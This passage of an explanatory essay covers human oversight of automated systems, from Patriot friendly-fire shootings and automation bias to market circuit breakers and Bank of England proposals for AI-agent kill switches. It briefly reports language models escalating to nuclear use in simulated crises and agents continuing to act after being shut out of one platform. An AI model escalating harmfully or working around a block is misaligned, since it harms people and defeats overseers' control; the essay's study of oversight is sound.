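The crew had poor information. The software's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

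British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so the short time to decide did matter. But waiting would have helped by bringing new information, and a working link to someone who knew about the returning Tornado might have provided that within the minute. The crew could not know that it was safe to wait, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

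### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people time to check the target again.

On 2 April, interference between radars produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker for the final approach, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

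The officer had the authority to prevent the shot and a pause in which to do so, but either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley regarded this as hindsight, much as Allspaw regarded the criticism of Knight Capital's engineers. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. They would have had no reason to abort the missile if they believed it was heading for a real target.

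### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Patriot engaged 11 targets in the 30 days of the campaign, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were on its own side. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that time, so there was one wrong shot for every 20,500 flights. Wrong shots were rare per flight but made up a large share of engagements because real threats were also rare, as they were for the laptop detector. The Defense Science Board added that some 60 batteries were watching these flights, so they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At two million observations, a failure that happens once in a million would be expected twice.

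The two alarms also differed in reliability, which the average does not show. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles, so the anti-radiation missile symbol seen by the crew that shot down the Tornado deserved much less trust than a ballistic missile track. The crew had not been taught this in training.

The board wanted better IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises, and better data links between units. It also wanted operators to have more control over each battery, though the Army had doubts about whether they were ready for this. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

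Extra human control can also take too much time. After the second shooting, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve every shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get that approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule might have done.

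A more recent case suggests that human approval is a weak safeguard when the person approving misunderstands the situation. In December 2024, the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on what turned out to be two F/A-18s returning to a nearby aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One crew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) and its data link with the aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the watch team believed both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", the officer on watch for the carrier's group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Navy investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor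 prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists had described the supervisor's difficulty long before the Patriot shootings. Writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, people watch the machine and take over when it fails.

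Experiments since the 1940s have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as Knight Capital's staff received warning emails without reading them. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. After the 2003 shootings, Army general Michael Vane asked how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

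Taking over is also hard, because skills fade when people do not use them and because an operator needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once has very little information. The machine may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until the fault was beyond control, as the insulin pump's program did when it sent more insulin into a leak.

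Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, a human supervisor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. At best, the supervisor can judge whether the results look acceptable. Designers who want people to check the details must make the computer work at a pace and by methods people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

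The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. But after 1991 the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and trained them less. Hawley argues that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. By 2017, instructors were teaching crews to question the software's classifications, but similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

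### How long people take to regain control

Bainbridge's paper is an argument and contains few measurements of how long a takeover lasts. The best come from cars that drive themselves but signal the driver to take over in situations the automation cannot handle.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases from earlier research. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on factors such as the driver's age, the traffic and what the driver had been doing.

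People who take over from an automated system also need time to regain control after they first respond. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divides 540 takeovers into two stages. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press a button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. One driver took 21.20 seconds over the second stage alone.

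Some real cars give much less warning than this. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signalled the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane. The table shows how far a car would travel in each of these times at 108 km/h (30 metres a second).

| Interval | Time | Distance at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
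| Warning from one test car before it left the lane | 0.47 s | 14 m |
| Warning from the other test car | 0.56 s | 17 m |
| Average takeover time in the 520 cases | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| Average reaction in the 540 takeovers | 3.12 s | 94 m |
| Average reaction plus regaining control | 7.01 s | 210 m |

The half-second warning was nearly useless, although a driver who was already watching the road might have seen the trouble coming and avoided the crash. The average time drivers need is also a poor basis for safety, since about half of them may need longer.

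*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that some researchers have concluded that drivers almost never regain stable control in certain situations, and that the car should then stop by itself without asking the driver to take over. A car can often do this fairly safely, but a Patriot battery under attack has no equivalent option, because holding fire may also get people killed. The driver's task is also simpler in one respect, because the danger is usually visible through the windscreen, whereas the Patriot crew had to judge an aircraft they could see only as a symbol.

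### How often people accept wrong advice

More time helps little if the supervisor simply agrees with the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. Recent experiments have found that it does occur, but less often than the Patriot story might suggest.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants identified an object, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice in 143 of 1,592 cases, or 9.0 per cent. The cadets did so in 20 cases, or 3.9 per cent. Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, more often.

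*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports similar results for pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Wrong advice from an AI led them to abandon a correct judgement about 7 per cent of the time, although the AI improved their performance overall. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. It may have made them worse, but there were few such cases and the pressure was simulated, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a crew would act if it might be killed within a minute.

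The rate depends heavily on who is being tested and how much effort it takes them to correct the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the other nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to examine the advice carefully.

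A trained Patriot crew might accept false alarms at a higher rate than 4 to 9 per cent. Participants in the West Point experiment formed an opinion before they saw the machine's advice, and the pathologists also made an initial assessment. The Patriot crew had no comparable starting point, because most of what they knew came from the symbol on the screen. The West Point experiment also measured only how often people followed a wrong recommendation, not whether they would notice a danger the machine had not flagged.

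The tendency to reject good advice also matters, because a crew that distrusts the system may let a real missile through. Hawley worries that in a mass attack, operators who insist on checking each target could be overwhelmed.

### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person rightly distrusting a warning system began just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, falsely reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation.

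The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. The system went on to report five missiles in all, and within minutes he told his superiors that the alarm was false. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed an attack either. Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

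Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had several minutes, some idea of what a real attack would look like, and a second set of sensors that did not share the satellites' weakness. He also had reason to doubt his software, whereas the Army had trained its crews to trust theirs. His case is good evidence that people who know enough about the world outside a warning system can contribute something the system cannot.

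Petrov could not launch anything, so the familiar story that he saved the world by refusing to press the button goes further than the record. His job was to assess the warning and report it. Soviet leaders would have made the decision, and they would also have learned that ground radar showed nothing. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. A government has obvious reasons to say this, but it is at least consistent with how the system was meant to work.

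Much of the story rests on Petrov's own recollections, given years later, and he described his decision as close to a guess. If he had confirmed the attack, he would have used up some of the few minutes the leaders had and made a disaster more likely, but nobody can say by how much. His one correct guess is also weak evidence of what other officers would have done in his place.

### Escalation in wargames

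No automated weapon is known to have started a war by mistake, so researchers have used wargames to study how it might happen. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, describes a game set in a future crisis in East Asia. The players could choose how much their forces would do without human approval. They sometimes gave machines more freedom in order to show resolve, and the speed of the automated systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

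The game, unlike the Patriot cases, shows how a person could calmly decide in advance to let machines respond at once, and then find that they had responded to an incident the person would have let pass. But because it was a single game, with rules and options chosen by its designers, it can show that such a sequence is plausible, not how likely it is.

More recent studies have used language models as the players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models act as opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. One model was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The escalation came from the deadline in the scenario, since the model did not run any faster.

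These results are evidence about the models, but much weaker evidence about what governments would do with them. A model risks nothing in a game, and its choices can depend on how researchers word the scenario. Human wargames share part of this weakness, because the players know that nobody will die. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions. Telling the models to imagine players who were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the simulated decisions, though real people with such views would presumably have played very differently.

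### What the law asks of supervisors

Lawmakers often respond to these dangers by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and in deciding who gets credit. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely with a button or something similar.

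These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that entered into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a Patriot battery.

Article 14's requirements are roughly right, but some will be hard to meet. Telling supervisors about automation bias may do little if correcting the machine still takes more effort than agreeing with it. The article also sets no minimum time for a decision. A company could provide a stop button and a trained supervisor but allow as little time for each decision as the insurance doctors who approved refusals in 1.2 seconds each. A regulator could reasonably decide that such oversight was not "effective", but nobody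 yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret the word.

For systems that identify people remotely, by their faces for instance, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose that each accepts a wrong match 9 per cent of the time, like the public in the West Point experiment. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept it in only

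0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081,

or about 0.8 per cent of cases. But if both look at the same blurred photograph beside the same confident score, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the true figure could be close to 9 per cent. A second person helps most when he or she has different information, as the Soviet radar operators did in 1983.

### When supervision works

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that in most of these failures, the supervisors never had a proper chance to supervise. On this view, people supervise well when they have time, information and authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues call having enough time "temporal capacity".

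Much of the evidence supports this reply. Experts on familiar tasks resist bad advice better than online workers do, and Petrov used a few minutes and a second source well. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had had a working link to headquarters, even with the same minute to decide. Hawley would keep supervised weapons, but he wants crews who know from experience when to trust the system, training built on difficult cases instead of drills, and designs that engineers can still change after real operators have tried them.

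But the reply does not show that every system can meet these conditions. Better training would not have made half a second enough for the drivers, and no data link will let a distant commander approve each shot in an attack by dozens of missiles. After decades of trying, Hawley came to doubt that anyone could reliably supervise a complex system that runs nearly by itself. Bainbridge had already written that when a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process at all.

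## Automatic halts: circuit breakers, kill switches and the harm of stopping

When a failure spreads too fast for a supervisor to respond, the simplest automatic response is to stop everything and give people time to act. A halt does not require anyone to know what is wrong, and an early one would have prevented most of Knight Capital's losses. But stopping also does harm. Traders who expect a market to close may rush to sell, and people who depend on a system may be harmed more by losing it than by its errors.

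Stock exchanges have used automatic halts since the late 1980s, so they provide most of the evidence.

### How a circuit breaker works

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. A presidential commission recommended a way to pause the market in a crash, and US exchanges introduced one in 1988. Under the current version, all US exchanges automatically stop trading shares if the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close during regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

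| Fall from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20 per cent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, a 7 per cent fall to 5,580 triggers the first halt. The 7 and 13 per cent limits can each stop the market only once a day, so trading does not stop repeatedly if the index hovers around 5,580. After a 15-minute halt, each share reopens with an auction. The exchange collects orders to buy and sell, then picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands. This gives buyers time to arrive and reduces any one panicked trader's influence on the first new price.

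A program can measure a fall in prices instantly, but the fall does not show whether the cause is a faulty router or bad news. The market-wide breaker also misses faults that hit only some shares. It did not trigger on 6 May 2010 because the index it used fell slightly less than the first limit of 10 per cent, although some shares traded at absurd prices. Regulators then added limits for single shares, known as price bands.

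The bands surround a reference price, which is roughly the average price over the last five minutes. Nobody can trade the share outside them.

| Share's previous closing price | Large companies and some funds | Most other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5 per cent either way | 10 per cent either way |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 per cent, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75 per cent, whichever is less |

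If a large company's share has averaged $40, it can trade within a band of $38 to $42. If sellers offer it at $38 for 15 seconds and nobody buys, the exchange where it is listed pauses trading in it for at least five minutes and then holds an auction. Some of these bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the day.

The bands catch sudden jumps much better than steady declines, because the reference price follows the market down. If a share loses 1 per cent a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5 per cent above its current price, so it stays inside a 5 per cent band. At that rate it loses a quarter of its value within half an hour without triggering a trading pause.

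### Kill switches for trading programs

A circuit breaker stops everyone's trading, including that of firms whose programs are working properly, whereas a kill switch can stop one firm or one program. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied in the EU since 2018, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without those records, it could stop a faulty program only by stopping all its programs.

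The regulation does not set a price or a loss at which the firm has to use the switch, and no timer turns trading back on, so someone has to decide when to stop and when to resume. The switch also does not undo completed trades. If Knight had used one ten minutes into its crisis, it would still have lost about $100 million, assuming losses at the average rate.

Stopping a program halfway through a task can create a new risk. For example, a trading program might buy shares and then sell futures contracts to protect the firm against a fall in the share price. If someone halts it between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without the protection. A well-designed switch would let staff or a simpler program close such positions, but some trading would then have to continue after the halt.

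### How sure people should be before they halt

The calculation for isolating a suspicious laptop applies to any halt. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, C the cost of a needless halt, and L the loss that a justified halt would avoid, after subtracting the disruption the halt itself causes. Halting is better when

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a payments company notices odd behaviour in its main system. If this is an attack, shutting down now would save $18 million. If it is harmless, a shutdown would cost $2 million in lost business and compensation. The company should therefore halt once it thinks an attack is at least 10 per cent likely, since 2 / (2 + 18) = 0.1.

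Now suppose that more shops come to rely on the company and give up their other ways of taking payment. The cost of a needless shutdown rises, and so does the certainty the company needs. To see how long this delays the halt, assume that staff initially put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, and that each further minute of odd behaviour doubles the odds (p divided by 1 − p). They reach the threshold after

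log₂(99 × C / L) minutes.

| Cost of a needless halt (C) | Probability needed | Time until the company halts |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10 per cent | 3.5 minutes |
| $18 million | 50 per cent | 6.6 minutes |
| $162 million | 90 per cent | 9.8 minutes |

A ninefold increase in C adds only about three minutes here, because the evidence keeps coming quickly. If the odds doubled once a week, as they might for a medical tool whose errors show up in death rates, the same increase would add about three weeks. If the evidence stopped accumulating when staff were 60 per cent sure, the company in the last row would never halt.

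The example also keeps L fixed. In a real crisis, L often shrinks as damage occurs, which raises the threshold while staff are still gathering evidence. If they wait until they are certain, a halt may come too late to prevent much of the damage.

The formula counts all costs equally, but the people with the power to halt may bear only some of them. A company that pays for every needless shutdown but passes the losses from real faults on to its customers will wait too long. A company whose customers bear the cost of shutdowns may halt too readily.

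A circuit breaker avoids much of this difficulty by keeping C small. Investors lose little if a market closes for 15 minutes without good reason, so a fairly weak sign of trouble is enough to justify stopping. Closing for the rest of the day does more harm, and the US rule requires a much bigger fall for that. Similarly, the University of Michigan's hospital could easily switch off its sepsis model because doctors could still diagnose patients without it.

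### What happened when markets stopped

In March 2020, as investors took fright at COVID-19, the S&P 500 hit the 7 per cent limit on four days.

| Date | Time of the halt | Index at the close, compared with the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.0 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2 per cent |

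On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, though it never reached the 13 per cent limit. These lower closes are weak evidence against the breaker, because a pause cannot remove investors' real reasons to sell. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market, with no significant sign of a rush to sell beforehand. But the exchanges were judging a rule they had designed and operated, and nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without it.

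China's experience was much worse. Its breaker, which took effect at the start of 2016, followed the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 per cent move paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 per cent soon after 1 p.m. After the pause, it fell to the second limit in about six minutes. On 7 January it hit both limits, and the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the breaker that night, after four trading days.

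A spokesman for the regulator said that the breaker had not caused the slump but had done more harm than good, partly through a "magnet effect". In this effect, traders sell sooner because they fear being unable to sell during a halt, and their selling pushes the price towards the limit.

Investors had other reasons to sell that week, as China's currency was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The CSI 300 rose by about 2 per cent on the first day without the breaker but fell by about 5 per cent on the next trading day, so removing the breaker did not end the slump. The speed of the falls after each pause is better evidence of a magnet effect, though it comes from only two days.

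The small gap between the limits probably mattered. After the first pause, Chinese traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. Something similar happened in New York on 27 October 1997, when the Dow reached its second limit less than half an hour after trading resumed. The limits then were 350 and 550 points, or falls of about 4.5 and 7.1 per cent. The first two US limits are now six percentage points apart, and reaching the second brings only another short pause.

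### Why a halt can attract the price

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of the magnet effect. In the model, one group of investors is more optimistic about shares than the other and borrows to buy more of them. In the basic version, a large enough fall in share prices closes the market for the rest of the day.

Suppose an optimist has $100 of her own, borrows $300, and buys $400 of shares. While the market is open, she can sell a few shares each time the price drops to keep her debt under control. Once a halt closes the market, she cannot sell, and a further 25 per cent fall would wipe out all her own money. She therefore has to sell enough shares to repay her debt before the halt. The only buyers are the pessimists, who will pay less. Everyone can foresee this, so the price starts to drop before it reaches the limit that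 triggers the halt.

In the model, the circuit breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile, and raises the chance that they reach the limit. But it also narrows the day's price range, because trading stops at the limit, so a regulator who looked only at the biggest daily falls might think it was working well.

The model is good evidence that rational investors could cause a magnet effect without panicking. It is less useful for deciding whether to have circuit breakers at all, because its market has no faulty programs and no missing information that traders could learn during a pause. A 15-minute halt also traps a borrower for much less time than an overnight one, so the model applies more directly to China's second limit than to the American halts of March 2020.

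The magnet effect is hard to test because a share that has fallen 4 per cent on bad news may well fall another 1 per cent anyway. Researchers have to show that prices speed up near the limit more than they would have without it. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders on the New York Stock Exchange hurried their orders as the market approached the October 1997 halts. On the Taiwan exchange, which then limited each share's daily movement to 7 per cent, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit, which would not make a crash worse, but only weakly towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction.

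These results fit the idea that traders fear long halts more than short ones, but the comparison is only suggestive because the markets differed in many other ways.

There is better evidence that pauses help traders find a sensible price. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, compared pauses on the Nasdaq exchange under the rules introduced after May 2010 with similar price movements that did not trigger a pause. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market absorb new information, but volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened after trading resumed. By contrast, a 2020 working paper from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found lower volatility after halts on European venues, although the gap was wider there too.

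When software is faulty, the main benefit of a pause is the time it gives people to find and stop the fault, and none of these studies measures that. A pause that leaves prices more volatile could still be well worth having if it prevents another loss like Knight Capital's. The five-second pause in Chicago on 6 May 2010 is the best-known success, but it was a single event.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

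Exchanges can resume trading on a timer because a halt leaves their computers intact and investors can usually wait. Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company that passes bills and payments between American doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, had neither advantage. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year.

On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter a Change Healthcare system that did not require a second proof of identity. They spent nine days inside the network before launching ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. When the company discovered the attack on 21 February, it cut its data centres off from the outside world. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told a Senate committee that this was very disruptive but the right thing to do, and that it stopped the malware from spreading to the group's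 other businesses.

The halt was quick, but resuming took much longer. Pharmacy claims were largely working again by 7 March, after 15 days. Electronic payments began to return on 15 March, and the company started restoring its software for medical claims on 18 March. It took until November, nine months after the attack, to report that its claims clearinghouse, which checks bills and forwards them to insurers, was fully restored.

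Meanwhile, doctors were still treating patients, but many could not bill for it. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94 per cent reported financial harm and 74 per cent said patient care had been directly affected, for instance because they could not get treatment approved. In an American Medical Association survey, 55 per cent of responding practices had used the owners' personal money to cover expenses. These percentages could overstate how common the problems were, because the practices in the most trouble may have been more likely to answer and both associations were lobbying for aid. But the amount of emergency money confirms that the problems were serious.

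UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to health care providers by the start of May, and eventually advanced about $9 billion in total. Medicare advanced about $3.3 billion. Providers had to repay this money, and Medicare recovered almost all of its advances within months. The advances kept providers solvent while the bills piled up, much as a central bank's emergency loan can keep a sound bank open.

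The attack and the disconnection both contributed to this harm, and nobody can separate their effects. The ransomware had already locked many of Change Healthcare's systems, so claims would have stopped even if the company had stayed online. Hospitals and insurers also cut their own connections and wanted assurance that the network was clean before reconnecting.

Change Healthcare had little reason to hesitate, because it could see that the attack was real. With p close to 1, even a very high C hardly matters. The decision would have been harder on 20 February if staff had noticed something odd but were only 20 per cent sure of an intruder. Cutting off a third of the country's patient records on that suspicion would have taken great courage, though it might have prevented the crisis.

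The halt took effect quickly, and the long delay came from rebuilding a system that had too few substitutes. Some providers switched to other clearinghouses, but setting up new connections took weeks, so those connections needed to be in place before the attack. Slower software would not have solved this problem, because the criminals were in the network for nine days, which was already long enough for people to find them.

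### The Bank of England and AI agents

Regulators now face the same questions about AI agents in finance. In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on agents in payments and markets because it expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The Bank also rejected Parliament's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was already simulating herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

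In a June speech, Breeden raised a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI as a topic for research. She also raised the questions of whether markets that use agents are resilient enough and whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* called the speech a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden discussed the regulation of autonomous AI again in September, in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026).

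Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, seemed to want an AI kill switch before regulation, judging by *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026), published on 30 September. On the same day, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) reported his warning that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before addressing regulation. He also called for rigorous testing of the most advanced models, according to *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026).

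A good argument for this order is that a rule requiring firms to stop their agents is of little use if nobody knows how to stop them safely. But firms that compete on speed have little reason to build an expensive switch, or to use it promptly, unless a regulator requires them to. Every algorithmic trading firm in the EU has a kill function because the law requires one.

A halt for AI agents also needs a measurable trigger. Existing circuit breakers already cover agents' trades on an exchange, because they respond to price regardless of who is trading. A new halt would be useful mainly if it acted before prices moved far, or if it covered activity that the breakers do not, such as bank withdrawals. It might trigger when many agents place similar orders at once, but agents that all sell on the same bad news may be right to do so. The Bank's simulations, which test which design features lead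 agents to herd, might eventually help distinguish herding from a justified response to news.

Firms' own kill switches would not be enough. The Bank's committee warned in November that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent did what its owner intended, Business Quarter reported. Each firm could check its own agent, find nothing wrong, and leave it running while the agents' combined actions left the market without buyers.

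Someone would also have to know which trades and payments came from agents. According to Business Quarter, firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented, and what authority it had. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s plan to develop a framework for this with industry, other regulators and AI companies. The FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses could be particularly valuable, because regulators would learn how often a proposed limit would have stopped agents needlessly before the limit took effect.

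It is also unclear who should compensate a customer if a regulator needlessly stops the customer's agent and a mortgage payment fails. The committee found that liability and compensation remained unsettled even for agents' ordinary mistakes.

Some of Breeden's other proposals would make a system easier to stop by reducing the harm of doing without it. She asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian scheme launched in 2022, and whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch. She meant these ideas mainly for recovering from cyber attacks, but they would also reduce C for a faulty AI system. Such arrangements would have helped Change Healthcare more than a faster kill switch. But they would be expensive, and a backup that ran the same AI model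 could share its fault.

### Agents in many firms and countries

A stock market is relatively easy to halt because its trades pass through a few exchanges, which can all follow the same rule. No single system handles everything AI agents do. A bank can block an agent from its accounts, but the agent may still be able to act elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did after Hugging Face shut them out.

The company that supplies the AI model might be able to stop many agents at once by cutting off access. That would be fast, but it could stop agents doing useful, unrelated work in hospitals or shops. It would not stop models that firms run on their own computers, and firms that had planned for an outage might switch automatically to another supplier. A halt at the exchange or payment system would be more precise, because it could block one kind of transaction and leave the agents running. Several operators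 would still have to act together, because otherwise agents could move their selling to whichever market stayed open.

National borders make that coordination harder. Bailey, who also leads the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers in August that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). If London stopped agents from selling a company's shares while New York did not, the selling could move to New York. Investors with access to only the London market would be trapped, and the others would have a reason to sell before New York stopped sales too.

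Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November Bailey called for countries to cooperate on testing models before and after release, and especially to involve China. Joint testing is a more modest goal than joint halts, because it doesn't require any country to let another stop its markets or companies. Even joint testing may be difficult. Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială* notes that President Trump has rejected any global oversight of the big American AI companies.

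Authorities could still agree in advance on narrower matters, such as whom to call at each exchange and how long a first pause should last. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) concluded that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. A short pause that several countries had rehearsed would probably be more useful than a permanent kill switch that no country was willing to use.

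## Undoing decisions already carried out

Even a well-rehearsed pause leaves all earlier decisions in place, and undoing them usually takes much longer than making them. The system made each decision by applying a rule to a standardized record, but the consequences may have spread far beyond the system.

Four obstacles can slow efforts to undo an automated decision. The effect may be physical, as when a pump has already delivered insulin or computers have crashed and a technician has to visit each one. The law may make the decision final. Other people may have acted on the decision in good faith, so that undoing it would harm them. Finally, the records may not show whom the decision affected.

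Each obstacle calls for a different response. A doctor may be able to treat the effects of a wrong dose. Even when a payment is final, the recipient may still owe the money and have to return it in a second payment. A person who relied on a wrong decision may deserve compensation. Missing records are worse in one respect, because they can make it impossible to identify the people who should be compensated.

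### When a payment becomes final

A share trade fixes the price, and settlement later moves the share to the buyer and the money to the seller. Settlement finality is the legal principle that nobody can revoke a transfer after a defined moment, even if one of the parties goes bankrupt.

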